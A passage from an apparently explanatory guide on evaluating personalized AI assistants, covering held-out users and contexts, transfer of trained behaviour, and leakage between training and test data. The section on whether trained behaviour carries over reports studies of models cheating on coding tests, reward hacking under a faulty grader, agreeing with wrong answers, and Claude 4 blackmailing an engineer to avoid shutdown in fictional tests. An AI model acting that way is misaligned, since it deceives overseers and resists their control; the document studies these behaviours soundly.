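| Average error in predicted stars (lower is better) | 0.452 | 0.383 | 0.465 | 0.258 |
| Reddit replies, grade | 1.71 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.15 |
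| Responses to news articles, grade | 1.86 | 2.03 | 1.55 | 1.65 |

The hypernetwork did as well on the unusual users as on the others in classification and writing, and much better in predicting stars, although one would expect unusual users to be harder to serve. Only its graded answers were worse for them, and the plain model's grades fell too. The last row comes from only ten people in each test set.

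The equal averages in classification also hide large differences between tasks. Accuracy on unusual users was 9 points lower for sorting news articles, 10 points higher for tagging films and about the same for citations. The unusual users' questions were easier for the plain model overall, so the hypernetwork's advantage over it shrank from 7.5 points to 4.9, a change that the hypernetwork's average alone does not show.

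A test on unusual users estimates performance for people whose profiles are far from the others according to one embedding model. This is neither worst-case nor average performance, and the distance may reflect what these people write about more than what they want. A company that plans to launch in hospitals will learn more from testing on nurses than from testing on the users farthest from the rest.

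Choosing test users by how much data they have also affects which users the score represents. Chen and colleagues tested on the 20 movie taggers with the most films and used the other 30 to train the adapter that all users start from. Even that shared adapter's accuracy was therefore measured only on heavy users.

### New people with familiar attributes

Two personas can have different IDs and still be alike in every way that affects how the assistant should respond. Suppose P07 and P41 are both nurses who read on their phones and want short answers. If P07 is in the training set and P41 is in the test set, the split is correct, but the model has already been trained on a user with the same needs. This is fine for a random split, because many real new users will also resemble existing ones. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as evidence about new kinds of user.

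In *One Prompt Does Not Fit All*, Li and colleagues tested whether their system works in other fields by adding 50 personas from science and technology and 50 from the humanities, none of which were in the main pool. But they had also built the main pool from occupations in computing, engineering, science, education and the arts. The added engineers work in a field the main pool already covers, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the system works in a new one.

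Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe PersonaChat as a test of "generalization to unseen persona attributes". Their PersonaChat split guarantees only that no profile is in both the training and test sets, so a vegetarian who swims may be in the test set while another vegetarian and another swimmer are in the training set. Their ALOE split, which separates clusters of preferences, comes closer to testing new attributes.

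Personas in a large collection inevitably share attributes. Zhou and colleagues count 1.09 million distinct personas but only 414 occupations. If every persona had one occupation, each occupation would have more than 2,600 personas on average, so nearly every test persona would share its occupation with personas in the training set.

Evaluators can make the attributes themselves disjoint, but this quickly reduces the data left for training. Suppose the 60 invented personas cover 12 occupations and 5 answer styles, with one persona for each combination. The table shows how many personas remain for training under different rules, before the evaluator sets any aside for validation.

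| What has to be new | Held out | Test | Training | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona | 12 personas | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| The occupation | 2 occupations | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Both occupation and style | 2 occupations, 1 style | 2 | 40 | 18 |
| Both, with 12 test personas | 6 occupations, 2 styles | 12 | 18 | 30 |

If test personas must be new in only one attribute, every persona in this example can go in either the training set or the test set. Requiring two new attributes at once leaves some personas unused, just as requiring both new personas and new questions leaves some combinations unused. For example, a persona with a held-out occupation and a familiar style belongs in neither set.

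If an evaluator holds out a share p of the values of each of k attributes, and the personas are spread evenly over all combinations, the test set contains a share pᵏ of the personas and the training set (1 − p)ᵏ. With three attributes and p = 0.2, the test set contains 0.8% of the personas and the training set 51%. The evaluator would need 1,500 personas to get a test set of 12.

A second drawback is that removing every nurse from training makes the training data less varied, and the hypernetwork results suggest that variety matters a good deal. In classification, increasing the number of clusters in the training data from 10 to 50 raised the F1 score on unusual users from about 0.51 to 0.56. Increasing the number of users from 20% to 100% of those available brought no such gain. A model trained without whole groups of people may therefore be worse than the one the company will release, which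 can learn from everyone.

An easier option is to test on new combinations of familiar attributes. The training set then includes nurses and people who want bullet points, but no nurse who wants bullet points. This tests whether the model can combine things it learned separately. Evaluators only have to keep all personas with the same combination in one set, so they lose no data. But the more attributes they count, the less a new combination guarantees that a test persona differs much from those in training. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 combinations, so nearly all of 60 personas will be unique. Nearly any split by persona would then count as a split by combination, even if each test persona differed from someone in training by a single answer.

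It is usually best to hold out some values of the one attribute that will be new after the launch. If two attributes matter, the leftover personas can still serve as extra test sets. In the third row of the table, 8 of the 18 leftover personas have a new occupation and a familiar style, and the other 10 have a familiar occupation and a new style. Comparing the two groups' scores gives a first indication of which kind of novelty is harder for the assistant, although with so few personas only a large difference would be informative.

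## Holding out deployment contexts as well

An evaluator who holds out twelve personas from the invented dataset still trains the model in all ten deployment contexts, so she doesn't learn how it would do in an eleventh. If the company plans to put its banking assistant into a pharmacy's app, she has to hold out some contexts too.

### What counts as a new context

Moving an assistant to another product can change its system prompt, domain, task or interface. The interface may be a chat window, voice, or a loop in which the model calls tools such as a search engine or an email program. Each of these four needs its own metadata field, because a single label such as "pharmacy app" doesn't show which of them changed. It is also worth recording both whether the model has tools and whether it uses them.

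System prompts need the most care because operators often reword them. A bank might change "You are a helpful assistant for our customers" to "Help our customers politely". If an evaluator treats each wording as a separate context, the old one may end up in the training set and the new one in the test set, and she will report a result on an "unseen context" when the model was trained on the same bank chat. She can avoid this by recording the prompt version and the context in separate fields and splitting the data only by context.

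| Field | Bank chat in March | Bank chat in June | Bank phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | C01 | C01 | C11 |
| System prompt | Version 1 | Version 2, reworded | Version 1 |
| Domain | Banking | Banking | Banking |
| Task | Answering questions | Answering questions | Answering questions |
| Interface | Chat, no tools | Chat, no tools | Voice, no tools |

A workable rule is to count two contexts as different if the same persona would want a different answer to the same request in each. Ana wants bullet points about her declined card under either wording of the chat prompt, but she can't see them on the phone line, so the phone line is a new context. A model may still answer differently when only the wording changes. An evaluator can check this by running the same test requests under several versions of the prompt, but she should report the result as sensitivity to wording.

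Context can also build up over several turns of a conversation or come from a document the user supplies, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. In these cases no field in the log will identify the context, so the evaluator has to write down what counts as a new one before she splits the data.

### Four blocks

Suppose the evaluator holds out 12 of the 60 personas and 2 of the 10 contexts (the coding helper and the car's voice assistant). Every example then falls into one of four blocks, depending on whether its persona and its context were held out.

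| | 8 familiar contexts | 2 new contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 48 familiar personas | 1,920 examples for development | 480 examples, only the context is new |
| 12 new personas | 480 examples, only the persona is new | 120 examples, both are new |

Each count is the number of personas times the number of contexts times five, so the development block has 48 × 8 × 5 = 1,920 examples. Testing new personas in familiar contexts shows how well existing products will serve new customers. Testing familiar personas in new contexts shows how well a new product will serve existing customers. The 120 examples in which both are new represent a new product used by new customers.

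To measure any loss, the evaluator also needs a score for familiar personas in familiar contexts. She can get this score by setting aside one of the five examples for each pair of persona and context in the development block. That gives 384 test examples and leaves 1,536 for training and validation.

The design comes from research on pairs, such as a drug and the protein it may bind to. In *A two-step learning approach for solving full and almost full cold start*, Pahikkala, Stock and colleagues (2014) listed four settings, in which the training data includes both members of a test pair (in other pairs), only the first, only the second, or neither, which they called a "full cold start". *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a simple way to build a full cold-start test. It divides the proteins into parts A and B, trains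 on four-fifths of the pairs within A, and tests on the other fifth. Pairs that join A to B form a second test set, and pairs within B form a third.

Training on the two mixed blocks would use another 960 examples, almost a third of the invented dataset, but the remaining 120 would then test less. If the model trains on the bank chats of Carla, one of the twelve new personas, it learns her preferences, and her coding requests then test only a new context. If it also trains on other people's coding requests, the remaining 120 examples test only new combinations of familiar personas and familiar contexts. That test would suit a company that already has all its customers and products, but not one about to launch.

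Validation needs new contexts as well as new personas, so the evaluator could hold out eight personas and one context from the development block. Of the block's 1,920 examples, this would leave 40 personas × 7 contexts × 5 examples = 1,400, or 1,120 after she sets aside a fifth for the familiar score. The final retraining can include the validation personas and context again, which brings the training set to 1,536 examples, the full block minus the fifth set aside for the familiar score.

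Two contexts are a very small sample of the places where people might use an assistant. An evaluator can learn little about a pharmacy from a coding helper and a car, however many examples they contain. A company that knows where it will launch should hold out the existing contexts most like the new one. Otherwise the evaluator can run the test five times, holding out a different pair each time, so that every context is held out once. This takes five rounds of fine-tuning, but it shows whether most of the drop in performance comes from one unusual context.

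In a real log, twelve randomly chosen users may never have opened either of the held-out products, which would leave the last block empty. The evaluator should therefore count the examples in each block before training anything. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* presents software that searches for good splits of biological data. The paper also proves that finding the best split is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, so the software finds an approximate answer.

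### Weighting the blocks by expected use

The sizes of the blocks reflect the evaluator's choices and not the company's future customers. Suppose the assistant gives a satisfactory answer to 84% of requests when persona and context are both familiar, 77% when only the persona is new, 78% when only the context is new, and 65% when both are. If she simply pools the three blocks with something new, she gets 76%. But the company may expect half of its requests to come from known users in known contexts, 40% from new users in known contexts, and 5% from each of the other blocks. The estimate is then

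0.50 × 84 + 0.40 × 77 + 0.05 × 78 + 0.05 × 65 ≈ 80%

The shares can be very unequal. *Next-Term Student Performance Prediction* (2016) counted student-course pairs in which the student, the course or both had not appeared in an earlier term. Only the student was new in 87% of these pairs, only the course in 4%, and both in 9%. (The paper's text and table give different totals, so these shares are approximate.) According to the table, the proportion of all pairs with a new student or course fell from 99% in the first autumn to 63% in the third, so weights that suit a launch will be wrong two years later.

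Tests of programs that predict which proteins interact have had the wrong mix of familiar and new proteins. Park and Marcotte found that these programs did much better on proteins that were in their training data, and that nearly all the usual test sets consisted of such proteins. But *SPRINT* reports that in a large database of human protein pairs, both proteins were familiar in only 19% of cases, one was new in 49%, and both were new in 32%.

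### When a user's wishes depend on the context

In the example above, the assistant lost 7 points on new personas and 6 on new contexts. If the two losses simply added up, it would score 71% when both were new. It scored 65%, so there is a further loss of 6 points, which statisticians call an interaction:

65 − 77 − 78 + 84 = −6

One possible reason is that the model has less information to use when both the user and the context are new. It can rely on a known user's habits in a new context, or on what most people want in a known context when the user is new, but here it has neither. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. When Bougie and colleagues tested PerceptUI on new questions and new participants, the separate losses added up to 5.7 points, but the model lost only 5.1 when both were new. An evaluator shouldn't read much into a 6-point interaction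 in the invented dataset, because a score from 120 examples has a wide error bar.

Descriptions of new users and contexts can make up for some of the missing training data. In *Dyadic Prediction Using a Latent Feature Log-Linear Model* (2010), a model predicted film ratings for 50 new users with an error of 0.80 on known films and 0.96 on new ones. With side information about the users and films, the errors fell to 0.71 and 0.75. A system prompt that explains the new context gives an assistant this kind of description, and a written profile can do the same for the user.

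A user whose wishes change with the situation is harder to describe. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tests assistants on such users. A language model invented 252 personas, each with eight "context factors", such as a colleague, a place or a tool, and a preference attached to each factor. One researcher, for example, wants her paper to stress classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen and computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park. The assistant receives eight earlier conversations and a new request, and has to work out which preference applies.

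Kim and colleagues made three cases for each persona, or 756 in all. In the basic case, at least one earlier conversation has the same context and preference as the new request. The second case adds a conversation in which the user wanted the opposite in a different context. In the third, the user has changed her mind. Eight of the ten models they tested scored 2 to 5 points lower on F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the history included an opposite preference from another context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, fell from 58.6 to 54.1. Its score over all cases rose from 55.8 to 76.3 when it received only the conversations that shared the current preference, so much of the difficulty was in finding those conversations.

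Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models and found that DeepSeek-R1 had applied a preference from the wrong context in 86% of them and Llama 3.1 405B in 40%. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The researchers built the conflicts between preferences into CUPID deliberately, so it can't measure how often real people have them. It does show why average scores for each persona and each context may not be enough to predict the score for a particular combination. If Carla wants one sentence from the bank and detailed steps from the coding helper, a model that has learned "Carla likes short answers" will give her too little detail in the coding helper.

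CUPID's contexts are situations in a user's life, and the same chat assistant serves the user in all of them. None of the models were fine-tuned on other personas or contexts, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the four blocks. To build them, an evaluator would have to hold out both personas and types of situation.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Most experiments on transfer between contexts measure how the assistant behaves, not how well it suits different users. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use "persona" for the character the assistant plays. They taught two small open models four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and cheating on coding tests by writing programs that pass only the visible checks. They trained each model separately on each habit under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models, and then also tested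 each one under other prompts.

How far a habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. The table gives the percentage of the time that models showed two of the habits. The rows for "You are a helpful assistant" come from Qwen3-4B, and the other rows are averages over three other training prompts.

| Habit | Training prompt | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
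| Mentioning goblins | "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Mentioning goblins | Three other prompts | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | "You are a helpful assistant" | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Cheating on coding tests | Three other prompts | 78.0 | 27.0 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default character, which the model adopts when it has no system prompt and which also influences its behavior under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to this character changes the model's behavior under all prompts, while training under a more unusual prompt changes it mainly under that prompt. To test this, they measured, before fine-tuning, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Habits trained under more distant prompts were more confined to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59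 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained models to answer under an unusual prompt as they would by default, and habits later taught under that prompt spread more widely.

A good score under the training prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the assistant will behave under other prompts, especially if the training prompt gives it a distinctive role. Evaluators should also look for habits from training that persist under prompts where they don't belong. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader. The model learned to cheat in 50% of its answers under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to.

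A change of interface can weaken a trained character too. Developers have fine-tuned open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to be, for instance, sarcastic, remorseful or poetic. A classifier could recognise the character from the models' chat answers with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models wrote emails during a task with tools, the score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Emails written without the tools showed more of the character, so the tool-use loop seems to account for most of the drop. But the classifier was trained on chat answers, so part of the drop may come from its difficulty with emails.

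Anthropic had a more serious version of this problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their training against harmful conduct consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the model worked on its own with tools, it sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, with responses in which the assistant behaved properly. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics, it fell to about 3%.

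Yet training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation. A test on new dilemmas of the same type would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, even though the model had not seen those particular dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on chats in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these chats raised the test scores as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The model also improved somewhat faster on the tests when they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training, although the tools were never needed. How much worse a model behaves in a new context therefore depends on how varied its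 training contexts were, so an evaluator should report those contexts along with the score.

Two other studies are closer to the question of serving users. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users, each with ten preferences that came up in earlier conversations and three that the assistant had to infer for situations nobody had mentioned. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ecological reasons may want similar cleaning products. All seven models did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. Adding a sentence that reminded them to consider the user's past preferences helped. With this reminder, every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did better on the inferred preferences than it had on the original ones without the reminder.

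Guo and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their result concerns preferences the model reads in the conversation, not behaviour it learned in training. Still, if one sentence in the prompt can make up the loss, an evaluator who sees a poor score in a new context should try a better system prompt before concluding that the model needs more training data.

New contexts are not always harder. In *DEEPER Insight into Your User*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model to revise a written description of a user after each batch of ratings, so that another model could predict the next batch. They trained it on users from six domains, such as books, recipes and films. Over four revisions, the prediction error fell by 29.4% for 4,159 test users in those domains and by 36.4% for 650 users in four new ones. These figures measure improvement from each domain's starting point, so the final predictions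 weren't necessarily better in the new domains. The task also stayed the same, and moving from book ratings to car-part ratings is a smaller change than moving from chat to tool use. The study didn't test known users in new domains, so it can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the users.

### Predicting behaviour in a new domain

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that transfer is fairly regular, although the results so far might suggest that it is erratic. They too use "persona" for the assistant's behaviour. They fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user, each time in one domain such as medicine, and measured how often the models did so in other domains such as cooking or home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings to produce many models that had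 the habit to different degrees.

For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. If p is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and q the rate in the new one, then

probit(q) ≈ α + β × probit(p)

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that shows the behaviour in 84% of its answers in the training domain will show it in about 54% in the new domain. If further training raises the rate in the training domain to 98%, the rate in the new domain rises to about 76%. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variance in all 14 pairs of domains. For flattery, it was close to the line of equality, so models flattered about as much in new domains as in the one they had trained on.

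An evaluator could use such a line to save work. Once she has tested several versions of an assistant in both the bank chat and the pharmacy app, she can estimate how the next version will behave in the pharmacy app from its results in the bank chat. But she needs those first pharmacy tests to draw the line, because α and β differ from one pair of domains to another.

The forecast is also less reliable for a model that was not used to fit the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the others, the median share of variance explained was 94% for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. After training on extreme sports, one model had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Unsafe advice also spread less when training updated only the last three layers than when it updated the first three, so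 a developer who changes which layers are trained needs to fit a new line. All the domains were topics of ordinary questions and answers, and nobody has shown that the same regularity holds when an assistant moves from chat to tools, or when the measure is how well the assistant suits a new user.

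## Checking that training and test data do not overlap

Even when Carla's ID is not in the training set, the model can have been trained on her questions, or its input can include a profile that reveals the answer she wants. Both are leakage, meaning that information about test users or test items reaches the model through training or its inputs. Comparing the user IDs in the training and test sets won't detect either problem. The table lists the main routes for leakage and a check for each.

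| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or near-identical prompts | Carla's request is a reworded copy of one in the training set | Compare every test prompt with every training prompt |
| A shared source | Carla's colleagues, who use the same templates, are in the training set | Count overlaps by employer or site as well as by user |
| A profile written from the reference answer | A language model read Carla's preferred answer and described her from it | Write the profile from her other examples and score the model again |
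| One generator for both sets | The same language model plays the training users and the test users | Repeat the test with another generator or with real people |
| An earlier training stage | The reward model learned from Carla's ratings | Search the data of every stage for test users and test items |
| Pretraining | Carla is famous, or the test is on the web | See whether her name alone helps, and whether the model can write out test items |

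### Matching the text

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants on conversations with simulated users and tested them on 138 tasks. The training conversations were developed from questions in public chat logs, while the tasks came from the researchers' own use of an assistant at work. Copies were unlikely because the sources were separate, but different people ask similar things, so the researchers also compared the text of the conversations and tasks.

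Lv and colleagues compared the opening message of each of 6,333 candidate training records with each test prompt. They checked whether the two texts were identical, whether their first 150 characters were identical, and whether one text contained the other, and found no matches. They then split each text into runs of two to four characters, gave rarer runs more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Two pairs scored above their threshold of 0.80. One, at 0.90, was a near-paraphrase about changes to social media algorithms, and the other, at 0.89, concerned assumptions about rent growth. They removed both training records, after which the highest similarity between the remaining 6,331 records and the test prompts was 0.75.

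Removing the training records and keeping the test prompts was sensible because it kept the test the same for every model. Even if leakage had raised the score on both tasks from 0 to 100, it could have added at most 1.4 points to the average over 138 tasks, while the two fine-tuned models gained 4.1 and 15.7 points.

Lv and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.010 over all 873,954 pairs. With so many pairs, this average would rise by less than 0.0002 even if every test prompt had an exact copy in the training data. The highest similarity for each test prompt is much more informative.

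The audit has two gaps. The measure that Lv and colleagues call semantic similarity compares spelling, so it can miss a paraphrase in different words. It would almost certainly miss a translation, and 110 of the 138 tasks are in Chinese. Comparing multilingual embeddings would help catch both. The researchers also checked only opening messages, although the training records average 9.3 user messages each and the simulated users reveal what they want gradually.

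Training and test data can acceptably share some prompts. New customers will ask why their card was declined, just as earlier customers did, so a test without any familiar questions would be harder than deployment. Evaluators should remove duplicates created by the way the data was made, such as a record processed twice. They should remove common questions only if they claim to test new questions as well as new users.

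*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) is built around 50 famous people and deliberately uses the same questions and candidate answers for those who differ on a topic such as politics or diet. One persona's preferred answer may be another's rejected one, so a model can't do well on these questions just by learning which answers are good. The dataset also has questions specific to each person. On those, a model fine-tuned on one person improved on other people's questions too, probably because the preferred answers had something in common.

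Training and test data that share no users can still overlap in the groups those users belong to. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of medical image models with four test sets of tissue images. Overlap was higher when counted by the site that supplied the tissue than by patient case, and overlap by site remained even where removing duplicate cases seemed to have worked. For an assistant, the equivalent of a site might be an employer.

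### Profiles that reveal the answer

A profile can leak the answer even if the user is new. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used datasets in which people had marked one of two answers to a prompt as better. These datasets don't describe the people, so the researchers had a language model read the prompt and both answers and infer a persona who would prefer one of them. A typical persona is direct and wants concise, specific sources. The researchers then trained a smaller model to answer prompts for a given persona.

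Using these personas on test examples is circular because each one comes from the reference answer and can reveal what that answer covers or how long it is. A real user fills in a profile before any answer exists. To check the personas, Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of the two answers each persona would prefer. With personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended answer 91% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the personas' accuracy but also shows how much they reveal. The researchers had told the model writing the personas not to reuse exact phrases, and students who read 80 of them found little copying in those written for the preferred answers. However, a paraphrase can still reveal what an answer contains.

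To fix this, they used a search model called ColBERT to find the training example with the most similar prompt to each test prompt, and gave the assistant that example's persona. Nothing from the test answer can then get into the persona. They reported results with both kinds of persona, on advice questions (BeaverTails) and on conversations with an assistant (Anthropic HHH). For the scores in the table, a judge model compared each method with and without personas, rating both personalization and quality. A score of 0 means the two versions won equally often, and 100 means the version with personas won every comparison that wasn't a tie.

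| Method | BeaverTails: retrieved | BeaverTails: from the answer | HHH: retrieved | HHH: from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 46.3 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 12.3 | 23.0 | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 36.8 | 41.6 | 8.4 | 23.0 |

Personas written from the answer gave scores 5 to 19 points higher than retrieved personas did in all six cases. In four of the six, the personalized answers lost more quality comparisons than they won when the personas were retrieved, but won more than they lost when the personas were written from the answer. Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because a retrieved persona comes from another question and will often suit the prompt less well.

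The effect was less one-sided when Balepur and colleagues gave the same persona to two models, one trained with personas and one without. Using personas derived from the answer increased the persona-trained model's lead in two of four comparisons and reduced it in the other two. This kind of leakage is therefore most misleading when only one model receives the persona.

Retrieval prevents the answer from leaking, but it borrows the persona from the training set, so it can't test how the assistant handles unseen personas. An evaluator can avoid both the leak and the reused persona by writing Carla's profile from her five oldest requests and testing on later ones, or by asking users to describe themselves. Balepur and colleagues did something similar in a smaller test, where eight students wrote 144 personas and rated the answers.

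### Shared generators and earlier training stages

If the same language model writes the training users and plays the test users, the assistant can learn that model's habits, such as when it mentions a missing detail or how it complains. Text matching won't reveal this problem, because the training and test data need not share any sentences. In *PersonaForge*, Claude Opus 4.6 did both, so Lv and colleagues repeated the test on 135 tasks with GPT-5.5 playing the users.

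With GPT-5.5 instead of Claude as the user, Claude's own score as an assistant fell from 88.2% to 79.7%, so it had apparently benefited from talking to a copy of itself. The open models scored higher with GPT-5.5 before fine-tuning, so it wasn't simply a harder user. The fine-tuned versions completed tasks about as well as before, but lost ground to their own base models on response quality and tool choice. The order of the systems stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact size of the gains.

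*WikiPersonas* depends even more on one generator. GPT-4 helped choose the people, wrote their questions and labeled which answers they would prefer. A model can therefore score well by learning which answers GPT-4 attributes to Bernie Sanders, even if Sanders himself would prefer others. Human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's choices, but they were also guessing what someone else would prefer.

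When two training stages split the data differently, the first stage can train the model on items that the second uses for testing. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, describe this problem in models that predict how beautiful people find an image. Developers first train a general model to predict an image's average rating, splitting the data by image. They then adapt the model to individuals, splitting the data by user. If both stages use the same dataset, the general model may have trained on images that the test users rate, and the averages it learned may include those users' own ratings.

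Chen and colleagues split the images once and used that split for both stages. For tests on new users, they also split the users, so no image or user appears in both the training and test sets. One weakness is that their validation set has new images but no new users.

The same mistake is easy to make with an assistant. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on ratings from all 60 invented personas, then uses it to fine-tune the assistant on 48 of them. The assistant's own examples exclude the other twelve, but the reward model has learned their preferences, and its scores transfer some of that information to the assistant. The developer should list the data used at every stage, including reward model training and any automatic prompt tuning, and search each list for the test users and test items.

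### What the model knew from pretraining

Few evaluators can remove anything from pretraining data, but they can look for signs that it included information about the test users or the test itself. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, only a person's name before each question. Its predictions of that person's preferences improved slightly, which suggests that its pretraining data included information about these people. The researchers treat results from using the name, or a profile GPT-4 wrote after being given the name, as an upper bound, because neither method would work for people who aren't famous, such as Carla.

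The check works for any dataset of public figures or authors. Before fine-tuning, an evaluator can run the model once with the real name and once with a meaningless label such as "user 17". If the model does better with the name, its earlier training data probably included information about the person, although the improvement may come only from the gender or nationality that the name suggests.

An evaluator can check whether a model has memorized test items by letting it keep writing after it answers a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this with 20 benchmarks on four public base models, which have been pretrained but not made into assistants. The researchers showed a model a few solved examples and one test question, let it continue past its answer, and searched the output for other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the complete question,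 any answer options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA is one of the datasets that Geva and colleagues split by writer. If a model has memorised most of the questions and answers, such a split would reveal almost nothing about how it handles questions from new writers. The check can't rule out overlap, however, because a model may have learned an item without reciting it word for word.

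The researchers also recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This penalty is too harsh to estimate ability, because the model might have answered some of those items correctly without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so it must have answered about 97% of those correctly. Either it is good at such questions or it had memorised more of them than the check detected. Testing it on new, unpublished questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

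Searching the training data is more direct when it is available. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) searched a model's training corpus for distinctive column names from a dataset on women's employment, and found all 753 test rows with their correct labels. Some column names differed slightly between the two sources ("k618" and "kids618"), so a search for exact copies of whole records could have missed the rows. Rare phrases from an assistant's test set are therefore worth searching for, as well as complete prompts.

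### How much the score can change

The clearest measurements of leakage between people come from studies that scored the same method twice, once with the data split by person and once with it split by row. Two recent ones used AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1.

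*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to detect whether a language model has answered a question correctly. Its dataset, ScientistQA, has several questions about each scientist. One detector is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The other removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) trained two standard classifiers to recognise leukaemia in 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people.

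| Task | Method | Split by person | Row-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts the model knows | Probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| ScientistQA, facts the model knows | Removing keywords | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | Probe | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | Removing keywords | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Leukaemia | LightGBM | 0.880 | 0.920 |
| Leukaemia | Support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.916 |

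The row-level split raised the probe's score by 14 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but the keyword method's by no more than 2.5. (The paper's text gives the probe 0.730 and 0.646 with the split by person, which makes the rises 17 and 16 points.) The two detectors look almost equally good with a row-level split but are 14 to 17 points apart with the split by person. A team using only the row-level split might well choose the probe because it takes less compute to run. Tong and colleagues warn that the split may not explain the whole change, because they also averaged five-fold results for one test and used single held-out sets for the other.

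Albzour found that splitting the data by row instead of by person, with everything else kept the same, raised AUROC by 0.039 for both classifiers. The classifiers used fixed image features. Albzour expects a larger effect when a network can adapt its features to individual patients, but did not test this. The split by person still gave optimistic scores. On a separate set of images from 28 other people, the classifiers scored only 0.744 and 0.781. This drop was larger than the effect of the row-level split, although those images may have been harder and 28 people is a small sample.

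The size of the effect doesn't carry over to assistants, because none of these systems is an assistant and the people in ScientistQA are the subjects of the questions, not the users asking them. With assistants, too, methods probably differ in how much they exploit what one person's examples have in common, so how the data is split can change which method looks best.

Leakage doesn't always raise a score. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, simulated it in systems that use a language model to recommend films or books. They trained the model Vicuna-7B on a random tenth of the target dataset, mixed with six times as much data from unrelated sources such as news and music. They built each of seven recommenders on both the contaminated model and a clean one. Contamination improved four of the seven on films and made three worse. On books, it improved three and made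 four worse, with relative changes in AUROC from −27% to +11%.

Further tests on three of the film recommenders suggest why. Training on data from the target dataset alone raised their scores by 14% to 25%, while training on unrelated data alone lowered them by 12% to 26%. Unrelated data contains nothing about the test, so it isn't leakage in the usual sense. But real training data is also a mixture, and harm from one part can hide the benefit of having seen the answers, so a low score isn't evidence that the test is clean. Contamination can also change how systems rank. For books, a system called BinLLM beat another, PersonPrompt, by 0.82 to 0.72 on the clean model but lost to it by 0.75 to 0.78 on the contaminated one.

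## Choosing the number of personas and the examples for each

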